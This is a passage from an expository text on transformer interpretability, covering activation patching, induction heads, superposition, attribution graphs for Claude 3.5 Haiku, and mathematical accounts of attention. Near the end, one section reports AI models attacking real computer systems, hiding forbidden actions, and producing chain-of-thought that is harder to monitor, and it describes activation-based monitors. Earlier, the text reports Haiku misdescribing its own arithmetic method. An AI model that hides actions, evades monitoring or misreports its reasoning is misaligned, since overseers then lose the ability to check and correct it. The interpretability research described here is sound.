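An attention map shows how much weight one head gives each position in its average. A weight of exactly zero means the head took nothing directly from that position, although the same information may arrive through another position or another head. A pattern that recurs over many texts, such as a head always attending to the preceding token, is a good reason to propose a function for that head. To establish a cause, researchers have to change something and measure the output, and what they change depends on the claim. To show that "waste" made the model call the review negative, they can delete or replace the word. To show that one head's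 attention to "waste" was responsible, they have to block that connection and leave the rest of the model unchanged. For a claim about the whole head, they can remove its output or replace it with the same head's output on a different text.

Replacing activity in this way is called activation patching, and its results can contradict the attention map. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer trained on a number-theory task with numbered coefficients as inputs. Coefficients 11 and 13 received the most attention, but patching showed the largest effect for coefficient 31, which had a weight below 0.01 in the head the paper lists. Coefficient 11 was not among the ten with the largest effects. The attention map correctly showed that prime-numbered positions matter, but it was a poor guide to which ones.

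Interventions can mislead too. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets three conditions for experiments that zero a single head: researchers should check exactly what their code removes, use a continuous measure such as log-probability, and compare the head with matched controls on texts they did not use to select it. The continuous measure matters because zeroing a head can change the model's confidence without changing its top answer. In a test of 144 heads, the five with the largest effects still had much larger effects than the controls on new texts. The evidence that those heads were specific to the task did not hold up reliably, so they may simply be important in general.

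## Algorithms found inside trained transformers

Removing a head can show that a model depends on it, but not what the head computes. In very small transformers, researchers can work out the computation from the weights. In larger ones, they have to combine partial readings of the model's internal activity with experiments.

### Reading a head from its weights

Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that have one layer of attention heads and no feed-forward layers. Apart from position, the vectors entering such a head are plain token embeddings, so the researchers could rewrite the head as two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If the columns of $E$ are the token embeddings and $U$ is the output matrix, the tables are

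$$\text{QK} = E^T (W^Q)^T W^K E \qquad \text{OV} = U W^O W^V E$$

The QK table gives the unscaled score between any current token and any earlier token, so it determines where the head attends. The OV table shows how much attending to an earlier token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these tables the head's QK circuit and OV circuit.

A head that completes "keep … in" with "mind" needs a high QK entry for "in" and "keep" and a high OV entry for "keep" and "mind". If the same head also completes "keep … at" with "bay", it must raise the wrong completions "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" too, because the OV table does not depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind when they read the tables of trained heads.

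Most heads in these one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying. When a head attended to a token, it raised that token's score, and the QK table restricted the copying to places where the token would be plausible. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a model copied. The tables describe each head completely, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to examine.

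### How an induction head works

A two-layer transformer can copy in a more general way. In the token sequence A B C A, an induction head attends from the second A to B, the token that followed the first A, and raises the score of B as the next token.

It needs help from a head in an earlier layer. This previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream. If it puts all its weight on position *j* − 1, the stream at position *j* becomes

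$$x'_j = x_j + W^O_1 W^V_1 x_{j-1}$$

where the subscript 1 marks the earlier head's matrices. The induction head, with subscript 2, computes its keys from this sum. Its score therefore includes the term

$$x_i^T (W^Q_2)^T W^K_2 W^O_1 W^V_1\, x_{j-1}$$

which compares the current token with the token *before* position *j*. If the matrices between the two vectors give a high value when the tokens are the same, the head attends to whatever came after the earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output enters another head's keys.

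In the following example, a match gives a scaled score of 5 and everything else gives 0. The current token is the A at position 5.

| Position | Token | Preceding token, from the earlier head | Scaled score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | start marker | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

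The induction head then uses its value and output matrices to copy the token it attends to. If full attention to a token would add 4 to that token's score, the head adds 3.9 to the score of B. This multiplies the probability of B by about 49 relative to that of a token that does not occur in the text.

A single layer cannot do this in the same way, because a head computes its score from the vectors at two positions. The vector at B contains no information about the preceding A until a head in an earlier layer adds it.

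To test the explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow each other are useless on such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also fit the explanation, since the matrices that should match a token with itself did so, and the ones that should copy it did too. When an induction head finds no earlier match, it attends to the start marker and adds little, as heads that use attention sinks do.

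Apart from the previous-token head and the induction heads, most heads in the model did not combine with each other in any substantial way.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Repeating a sequence is a simple case of in-context learning, which means using the context to make better predictions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. The paper measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This difference is larger when a model gains more from the extra context.

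In the models they followed through training, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to cause a bump in the overall training loss. One-layer models formed no induction heads and gained little from longer context.

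Something else could have changed at the same time, especially since most of the models had trained on the same tokens in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that even one layer could produce an induction head. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(a))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here *a* is a trained number, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. One-layer models with these mixed keys did develop in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than they did without mixed keys. Because the change in architecture was small and aimed at one mechanism, this result is better evidence than the timing.

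The strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning came from removing heads. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all the measured in-context learning, while removing most other heads increased it. The measure is a difference between two losses, so it can rise when a removal harms the model's ordinary predictions and leaves more errors that the model can correct using context.

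Olsson and colleagues did not run removal tests on their largest models, but in a model with 13 billion parameters they found heads that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one, such as a month followed by an animal. These examples make a wider role for induction heads plausible, but the researchers had only correlational evidence, which they rated as medium, that these heads supply most in-context learning in large models.

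Later work found that the answer depends heavily on the measure. In-context learning usually means doing a new task from a few examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task the examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for a task, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer.

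They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score overlapped little or not at all, although heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads hurt it substantially.

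Measured by the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used, the result reversed in models above 345 million parameters, where induction heads mattered more than function vector heads. The two papers therefore conflict less than their main claims suggest. Many function vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training, but the researchers saw no heads change in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

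*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but these models relied on induction heads more than an ordinary model did.

The number of induction heads in a model can also be a misleading measure of how well it copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, counting heads whose attention to the right token passed a cut-off. Models with a dedicated copying component had four such heads and copied random sequences better. Ordinary transformers may therefore form so many because they need to copy and have no other component for it.

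Heads can also compensate for each other. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studied how training shapes heads and found that some induction heads in a 160-million-parameter model weakened while others grew stronger. It found no such trade-off in a 14-million-parameter model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly treats the two-head circuit as sufficient in the small attention-only model but describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

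### Features and superposition

Researchers have often found feed-forward neurons harder to interpret than attention heads. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often look for features, which are properties that a pattern of activity across many neurons can represent.

The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A vector with two entries has room for only two perpendicular directions. It can still represent three features if their directions are 120° apart:

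$$d_1 = (1,\,0) \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87) \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

When only the first feature is active, the vector is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which leaves the right answer. When the first two features are active together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out.

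Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once, and it works better in longer vectors. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.04, so a very large number of features can share the space with little interference between any two.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders try to recover the features. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the output of feed-forward layers from their input, while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. Researchers then label each unit by looking at texts that activate it. A label does not show that the unit affects the answer, so researchers also use causal interventions, as they do with attention heads. If a feature adds $a\,d$ to the model's activity, where *d* is its direction, the experimenter can change *a* to another value $a'$ and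 add the difference:

$$m' = m + (a' - a)\,d$$

Setting *a* to zero removes the feature, and setting it to a negative number pushes the model in the opposite direction. Inserting a feature from another prompt tests whether the model can use it in the current one.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons in much larger models are also easy to interpret.

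A blog post by testingthewaters (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, describes a related Goodfire result for language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts layers raised the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that few neurons matter for any one token, although those neurons could still serve several unrelated functions in different texts. If Cammarata is right, researchers could study many models' neurons directly, without training a second network to stand in for them.

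### Tracing a computation feature by feature

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and later ones.

For each prompt, the researchers replaced the feed-forward neurons with these features and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They kept the attention weights from the original run. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. These contributions form an attribution graph. The researchers pruned it to its strongest connections and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

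The graph describes the substitute, so it gives only a hypothesis about the original model. To test the hypothesis, Lindsey and colleagues changed the same features in the original and checked the effect on its output.

#### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it could have reached the answer in two steps by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph contained the two-step path, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

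When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the Texas features largely unchanged, and the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most informative of these tests. Damaging a model can change its answer for many reasons, but a wrong account of the intermediate step would be unlikely to predict a change to "Sacramento".

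The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step path to reach its answer. Swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed stronger interventions, which may mean those features fit the circuit less well.

#### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any word of the second line. They had expected the model to write the line without preparation and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

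Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". The features also affected words before the rhyme. They contributed to "like" in the original line by activating features for comparisons, and suppressing them changed that wording to suit "habit".

When the researchers altered planned words at other positions in the poem, the probability of the final word did not change. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In a poem about moonlight, it wrote a line about a meadow's "verdant green" instead of one ending in "peaceful night".

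These insertions show that a word represented at the line break can shape a whole line, but not how often the model represents one there without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

#### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 showed two main calculations in parallel. One combined rough sizes, a number near 36 and a number near 60, to estimate a sum near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. The schoolbook method instead adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1, and adds the tens.

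When the Anthropic team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which kept the approximate size but had the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest an answer ending in 2. The results support the separation between size and last digit better than they support any simple rule for predicting the digit after an intervention.

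The feature for 6 + 9 also appeared in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In one, the model predicted 1995 as the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, and 36 + 1959 = 1995. Replacing the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998, so the model was using the same feature to add here as in written addition problems.

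When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This method is correct, but it does not match the parallel calculations in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training data, and learned to calculate by a separate process. Its description of its own method is therefore weak evidence about that method.

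### How much of the model the tracing captures

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they say they explain only a small fraction of what the model did even in these cases. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error for Haiku was about 22%, and errors grow when an intervention passes through many layers.

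Because the method freezes the attention weights, it traces the information that heads move but does not explain why they attend where they do. This distinction matches the two tables of Elhage and colleagues. In one prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", features for antonyms seemed to work partly by changing where heads attended, which the graph could not show.

The interventions are also often stronger than anything the model would normally produce. To turn a request for an antonym into one for a synonym, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength. The method of intervention also guarantees that some effects on intermediate features will agree with the graph. The change in the model's final answer is more convincing because the method does not guarantee it.

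### When several explanations fit

A deeper objection is that even a successful explanation may not be the only one. Suppose a network takes two yes-or-no inputs, *A* and *B*, and answers yes when exactly one of them is true. It could compute either of these:

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

They give the same answer for all four possible inputs, so testing on inputs cannot distinguish them. An experimenter has to examine the internal components, and even then, different sets of components may reproduce the behaviour, or the same components may fit more than one description.

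*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence is enough to determine a single explanation. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon because it did not correct for making many comparisons. The paper points to similar false findings in AI, where several methods, including causal ones, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

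Researchers often test whether a network uses an algorithm by mapping the algorithm's variables, such as the carried 1 in addition, to activity inside the network. They change the activity that stands for a variable and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that this test has a related problem, because almost any algorithm will match almost any network if the mapping can be any function.

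The addition example shows why. Suppose a network's activity contains enough information to recover 36 and 59. A sufficiently complicated mapping can calculate the carry from those numbers, and the researchers can then label the result as the network's carry variable, even if the network never uses one. To simulate a change in the carry, the mapping can select another network state that happens to give the required answer. The mapping would then do the arithmetic that the researchers attribute to the network.

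Researchers can restrict the mapping, for example by requiring every variable to correspond to a direction in the activity, so that the mapping itself can do little of the algorithm's computation. But this restriction relies on an assumption about how networks represent information. A network that used the algorithm would still fail the test if it represented a variable in a more complicated way.

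Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. A network with random weights is one useful comparison, as in the earlier test of neurons against sparse autoencoders. In trained networks, researchers can look for an intervention for which two candidate explanations imply different results.

Sutter and colleagues' objection applies less strongly to circuit tracing. The researchers did not train the transcoder to find the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. But they chose the groups by hand, and a different transcoder might have divided the activity differently. The Sacramento result is strong evidence that something in the model represents the state and affects the answer, but weaker evidence for the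 exact boundaries of the features in the diagram.

Sometimes several circuits fit a model's behavior because the model contains more than one. Haiku's direct route from Dallas to Austin and its route through Texas both contributed to the same answer, so neither is the only true circuit.

### From complete mechanisms to readable activity

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on problems where it could measure practical progress.

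Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to break models into interpretable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour, but a complete account proved difficult. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction.

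One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less useful for checking what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate cases in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and those investigations often depend on what the model represented when it acted.

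Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have progressed further than efforts to explain its mechanisms completely. Anthropic already bases monitors for deployed models on these tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a recent tool for reading internal activity. Like the logit lens, it reads out tokens from an intermediate layer, but it also estimates the effect of the remaining layers. A Jacobian is a matrix of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions to get one matrix per layer, which can turn that layer's activity into readable concepts.

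Some positions give very noisy Jacobians, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activity together and learned how much weight to give each group. The learned weights mostly discarded groups that gave poor readings. On their tests, the new version recovered the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They present the work as preliminary.

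A lens of this kind could reveal "Texas" partway through the Dallas prompt much faster than an attribution graph could. It would not explain how the model got from Dallas to Texas, and researchers would still need an intervention such as the swap with California to show that the model used Texas to find the capital.

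## Other mathematical descriptions of attention

The attention formula is identical to one from statistics and nearly identical to one from the theory of memory. Researchers have also described attention as fitting a model to examples, as probabilistic inference, and as the motion of particles. Some of these descriptions are identities, meaning they give the same numbers as attention for every input. Identities can't be wrong, but we may learn little from them about what a trained model does. The other descriptions hold only for simplified attention heads or concern behaviour, so experiments can support or undermine them.

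### Kernel smoothing

To estimate the price of a house from recent sales, a statistician can average the known prices and give more weight to similar houses. This method is kernel smoothing, and the kernel is the function $\kappa$ that measures similarity. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, pointed out that attention has the same form:

$$\text{smoother: } \sum_j \frac{\kappa(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_l \kappa(x_i, x_l)}\, v_j \qquad\quad \text{attention: } \sum_j \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}}}\, v_j$$

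The two are identical if $\kappa$ is $e^{q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_k}}$. Only the word "kernel" is used loosely, since its strict definition requires symmetry and positive semi-definiteness. The similarity between two houses is the same in both directions, but a head has different matrices for queries and keys, so its scores need not be symmetric. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that attention can learn any kernel that violates both conditions.

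Rewriting the kernel in terms of distance reveals something that the usual formula hides:

$$e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}} = e^{|q|^2/2\sqrt{d_k}} \; e^{|k_j|^2/2\sqrt{d_k}} \; e^{-|q-k_j|^2/2\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The first factor is the same for every key, so it cancels in softmax. The last factor is a bell curve centred on the query. The middle factor gives longer keys more weight, wherever the query is. In the three-token example from earlier, the query (2, 0) is equally far from the keys (1, 0) and (2, 1), but their weights were 0.187 and 0.768, entirely because (2, 1) is longer.

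Tsai and colleagues also tried other kernels in small models. On German-to-English translation, the usual kernel scored 33.98 BLEU, a bell curve based on distance scored 34.26, and the squared dot product scored 32.72. Training failed with the plain dot product. They attribute this to negative scores, which a smoother does not allow. The linear attention described earlier also uses plain dot products, but it does not divide by their sum, which can be close to zero. Using one matrix for both queries and keys lowered the translation score only to 33.78 and slightly improved prediction of English text. Asymmetry therefore mattered little in these models, but this is weak evidence about much larger ones.

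### Associative memory

A Hopfield network, a design from 1982, stores patterns and recovers a whole pattern from a partial or damaged copy. It has an energy, a number that is low near the stored patterns, and each update moves the network's state downhill. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version whose patterns can be any vectors. Its energy for a state $\xi$ and stored patterns $k_j$ is

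$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_j e^{\beta\, \xi \cdot k_j} + \frac{1}{2}\,\xi \cdot \xi + \text{constant}$$

Its update rule looks like this beside the attention formula:

$$\text{memory: } \xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_j \text{softmax}(\beta\, \xi \cdot k)_j\, k_j \qquad\quad \text{attention: } \sum_j \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)_{\!j} v_j$$

If the state is the query and $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the weights are the same as in attention. But the memory returns an average of the keys, while attention returns an average of the values. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore multiply the memory's result by another matrix, which is equivalent to computing each value from its key. An ordinary head computes values directly from the token vectors, so the equivalence needs this adjustment for the output.

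In the three-token example, one update moves the state from (2, 0) to (1.72, 0.81) and lowers the energy, leaving out the constant, from −2.37 to −2.76. With further updates, the state converges to about (1.73, 0.87), which is near the third key, (2, 1), but not on it. Almost all of the drop in energy comes from the first update. *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) notes that the update is the same as a gradient-descent step of size 1 on the energy.

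Ramsauer and colleagues proved that a single update retrieves a pattern almost exactly if its key is well separated from the others. The number of random patterns the memory can hold grows exponentially with the length of the vectors. If a few keys are close together, the state settles on a blend of them, and if no key stands out, it settles near the average of them all. They report that transformer heads in the first layers mostly average over everything, while heads in higher layers more often average over a subset.

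The capacity theorem assumes randomly placed keys, which trained models don't have. It shows how much a head could store under good conditions, but not how much any actual head retrieves.

### Gradient descent inside the network

Induction heads are one explanation of in-context learning. Another is that the layers fit a small model to the examples in the prompt as they process it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) showed that one attention head without softmax can carry out one step of this fitting exactly.

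Suppose the prompt contains inputs $x_j$ with answers $y_j$, and the small model predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$. Its loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j (w \cdot x_j - y_j)^2$$

Starting from $w = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_j y_j x_j$. The prediction for a new input is then

$$w \cdot x = \eta \sum_j (x \cdot x_j)\, y_j$$

The right-hand side is linear attention with query $x$, keys $x_j$ and values $y_j$, multiplied by $\eta$.

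The two examples are $x_1$ = (1, 0) with $y_1$ = 2 and $x_2$ = (0, 1) with $y_2$ = 1. The query is (1, 1) and the step size is 0.5. The weights start at zero, so both predictions are 0, the errors are −2 and −1, and the gradient is (−2, −1). The step changes the weights to (1, 0.5), so the prediction for the query is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

The attention head produces this result without computing new weights. The query's dot product with each key is 1, so the weighted sum of the values is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, and half of that is 1.5.

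The weights that fit both examples perfectly are (2, 1), which predict 3, so one step covers half the distance. If the first layer also subtracts the new prediction for each example from that example's answer, the answers become 1 and 0.5. A second layer can then add 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75, for a total of 2.25, as a second gradient step would.

#### Tests on trained models

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, most with ten examples each. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched those they had constructed by hand, and its errors grew in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that no single layer of this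 kind can beat one gradient step in the paper's regression setting.

Attention matches gradient descent less closely as the models become more realistic. Deeper linear models did better than plain gradient descent, which matched them only with an added step that also transforms the inputs. The agreement was worse with softmax and normalisation. When inputs and answers came as separate tokens, the first layer had to join each pair before the second could take a gradient step. This resembles the copying done by the previous-token head in an induction circuit.

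All these models were trained only on regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that a transformer that *can* run gradient descent does not necessarily do so after training on ordinary text. They gave LLaMA 7B up to eight examples of tasks such as classifying news articles, either in the prompt or as training data for gradient descent. For gradient descent, they fine-tuned either the whole model or only one layer's value matrix.

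Prompting with examples usually gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42% accuracy, and 512 examples gave 69%. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Another difference is that the model's answers depended on the order of the examples in the prompt, while a gradient step on all the examples at once does not depend on their order. Variants of gradient descent that do depend on order were still much less sensitive to it than prompting was.

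Shen and colleagues also found that LLaMA has far fewer near-zero weights than the hand-built construction. This is their weakest argument, because von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and dense matrices can have the same products. The comparisons with fine-tuning are much better evidence, but mainly against the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the language model itself. Gradient descent could still be updating a small model represented somewhere in the network's activity, and Shen and colleagues could not test every place where it might be. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

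Later work studies attention that is closer to what real transformers use, but it has not settled the question. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax may learn to classify by gradient descent with a kernel, which would combine two of the descriptions given here.

### Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the training text instead of the network. A prompt pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then continues "Marie Curie was". A model that has read many biographies can infer that the task is to give nationalities, and answer "Polish". On this view the examples teach the model nothing new about Curie. They identify which of the tasks it already knows is the right one:

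$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose "give the nationality" and "give the occupation" are equally likely at first, and each example is four times as probable under the nationality task. After three examples, the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of the nationality task.

Xie and colleagues assume that each training document has one hidden concept, which governs how a chain of hidden states produces the words, and that the model has learned the distribution of documents perfectly. A prompt differs from the training documents because it joins unrelated examples, whereas a biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They prove that the model still approaches the best possible answers as examples accumulate, provided each example carries more information about the task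 than these unnatural joins destroy. Longer examples should therefore help, because they carry more information.

They tested this on artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and in-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompt used a concept not in the training text. The theory doesn't explain why going from 12 to 16 layers raised accuracy from 81% to 85% with no change in the loss on held-out text. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 96%, so the Bayesian description is not specific to attention.

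*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) explains why other networks can also make Bayesian predictions. A predictor minimises its average loss by giving every answer its true probability given the context, which by Bayes' rule is the weighted average over tasks. This result holds for any architecture, but it doesn't show which architectures can reach that minimum.

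To find out, they used problems whose exact Bayesian answer is known. In one, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner. After 16 pairs, four partners remain, and a perfect reasoner gives each a probability of one quarter. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so a model cannot memorise them. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the correct uncertainty by only 0.003 bits on average. Recurrent networks did about as well on this problem, but attention had an advantage in looking up an arbitrary earlier pair:

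| Network | Secret code, error in bits | Tracking a changing hidden state, error in bits | Looking up a pair, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |

The table comes from a separate comparison of architectures, which is why the transformer's error on the code differs slightly.

#### Do language models pass the test?

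*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested pretrained models on data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. After seeing 50 flips, a model can predict the next one immediately, or invent 25 more flips before predicting. A Bayesian who knows that order is irrelevant must give the same prediction on average either way, because invented flips are not evidence. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

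Falck and colleagues found that Llama 2, Mistral and most of the GPT models they tested generally passed with 25 generated coin flips, although GPT-4 failed for some coins. Failures were more common with 100 flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

That conclusion is too broad. The test rules out a Bayesian who is certain that order doesn't matter, but order does matter in the ordinary text that models are trained on. Xie and colleagues' own theory treats a prompt as an ordered document, and the accuracy of their small models varied by 10 to 40 percentage points when they reordered the examples. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that exact equivalence fails for present models and proposes measuring the size of the deviation. *From Drift to Coherence*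 (2026) explains that a system that satisfies the martingale property behaves as if it had consistent uncertainty about a hidden quantity, even if nobody has specified its prior beliefs.

Calling a model Bayesian also doesn't specify which tasks it assigns probability to. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on tasks such as predicting balls drawn from urns. Suppose training included only two urns, one 90% red and one 50% red, and a new prompt shows three red balls and one blue. A memorising Bayesian predictor starts with equal probability on those two urns and none on any others, and gives the next ball a 0.72 probability of being red. A generalising Bayesian predictor starts with equal probability on every possible mixture and gives 0.67. The difference matters more for an urn that is 20% red, because the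 memorising predictor can never give red a probability below 0.5.

The transformers behaved like the generaliser when training included many urns. With an intermediate number of urns, they often generalised early in training and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between a strategy's loss and its complexity. Their formula, with three fitted constants, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights.

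### Interacting particles

The last description follows the token vectors from layer to layer. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat each token as a particle on a sphere and depth as time. Each particle moves according to

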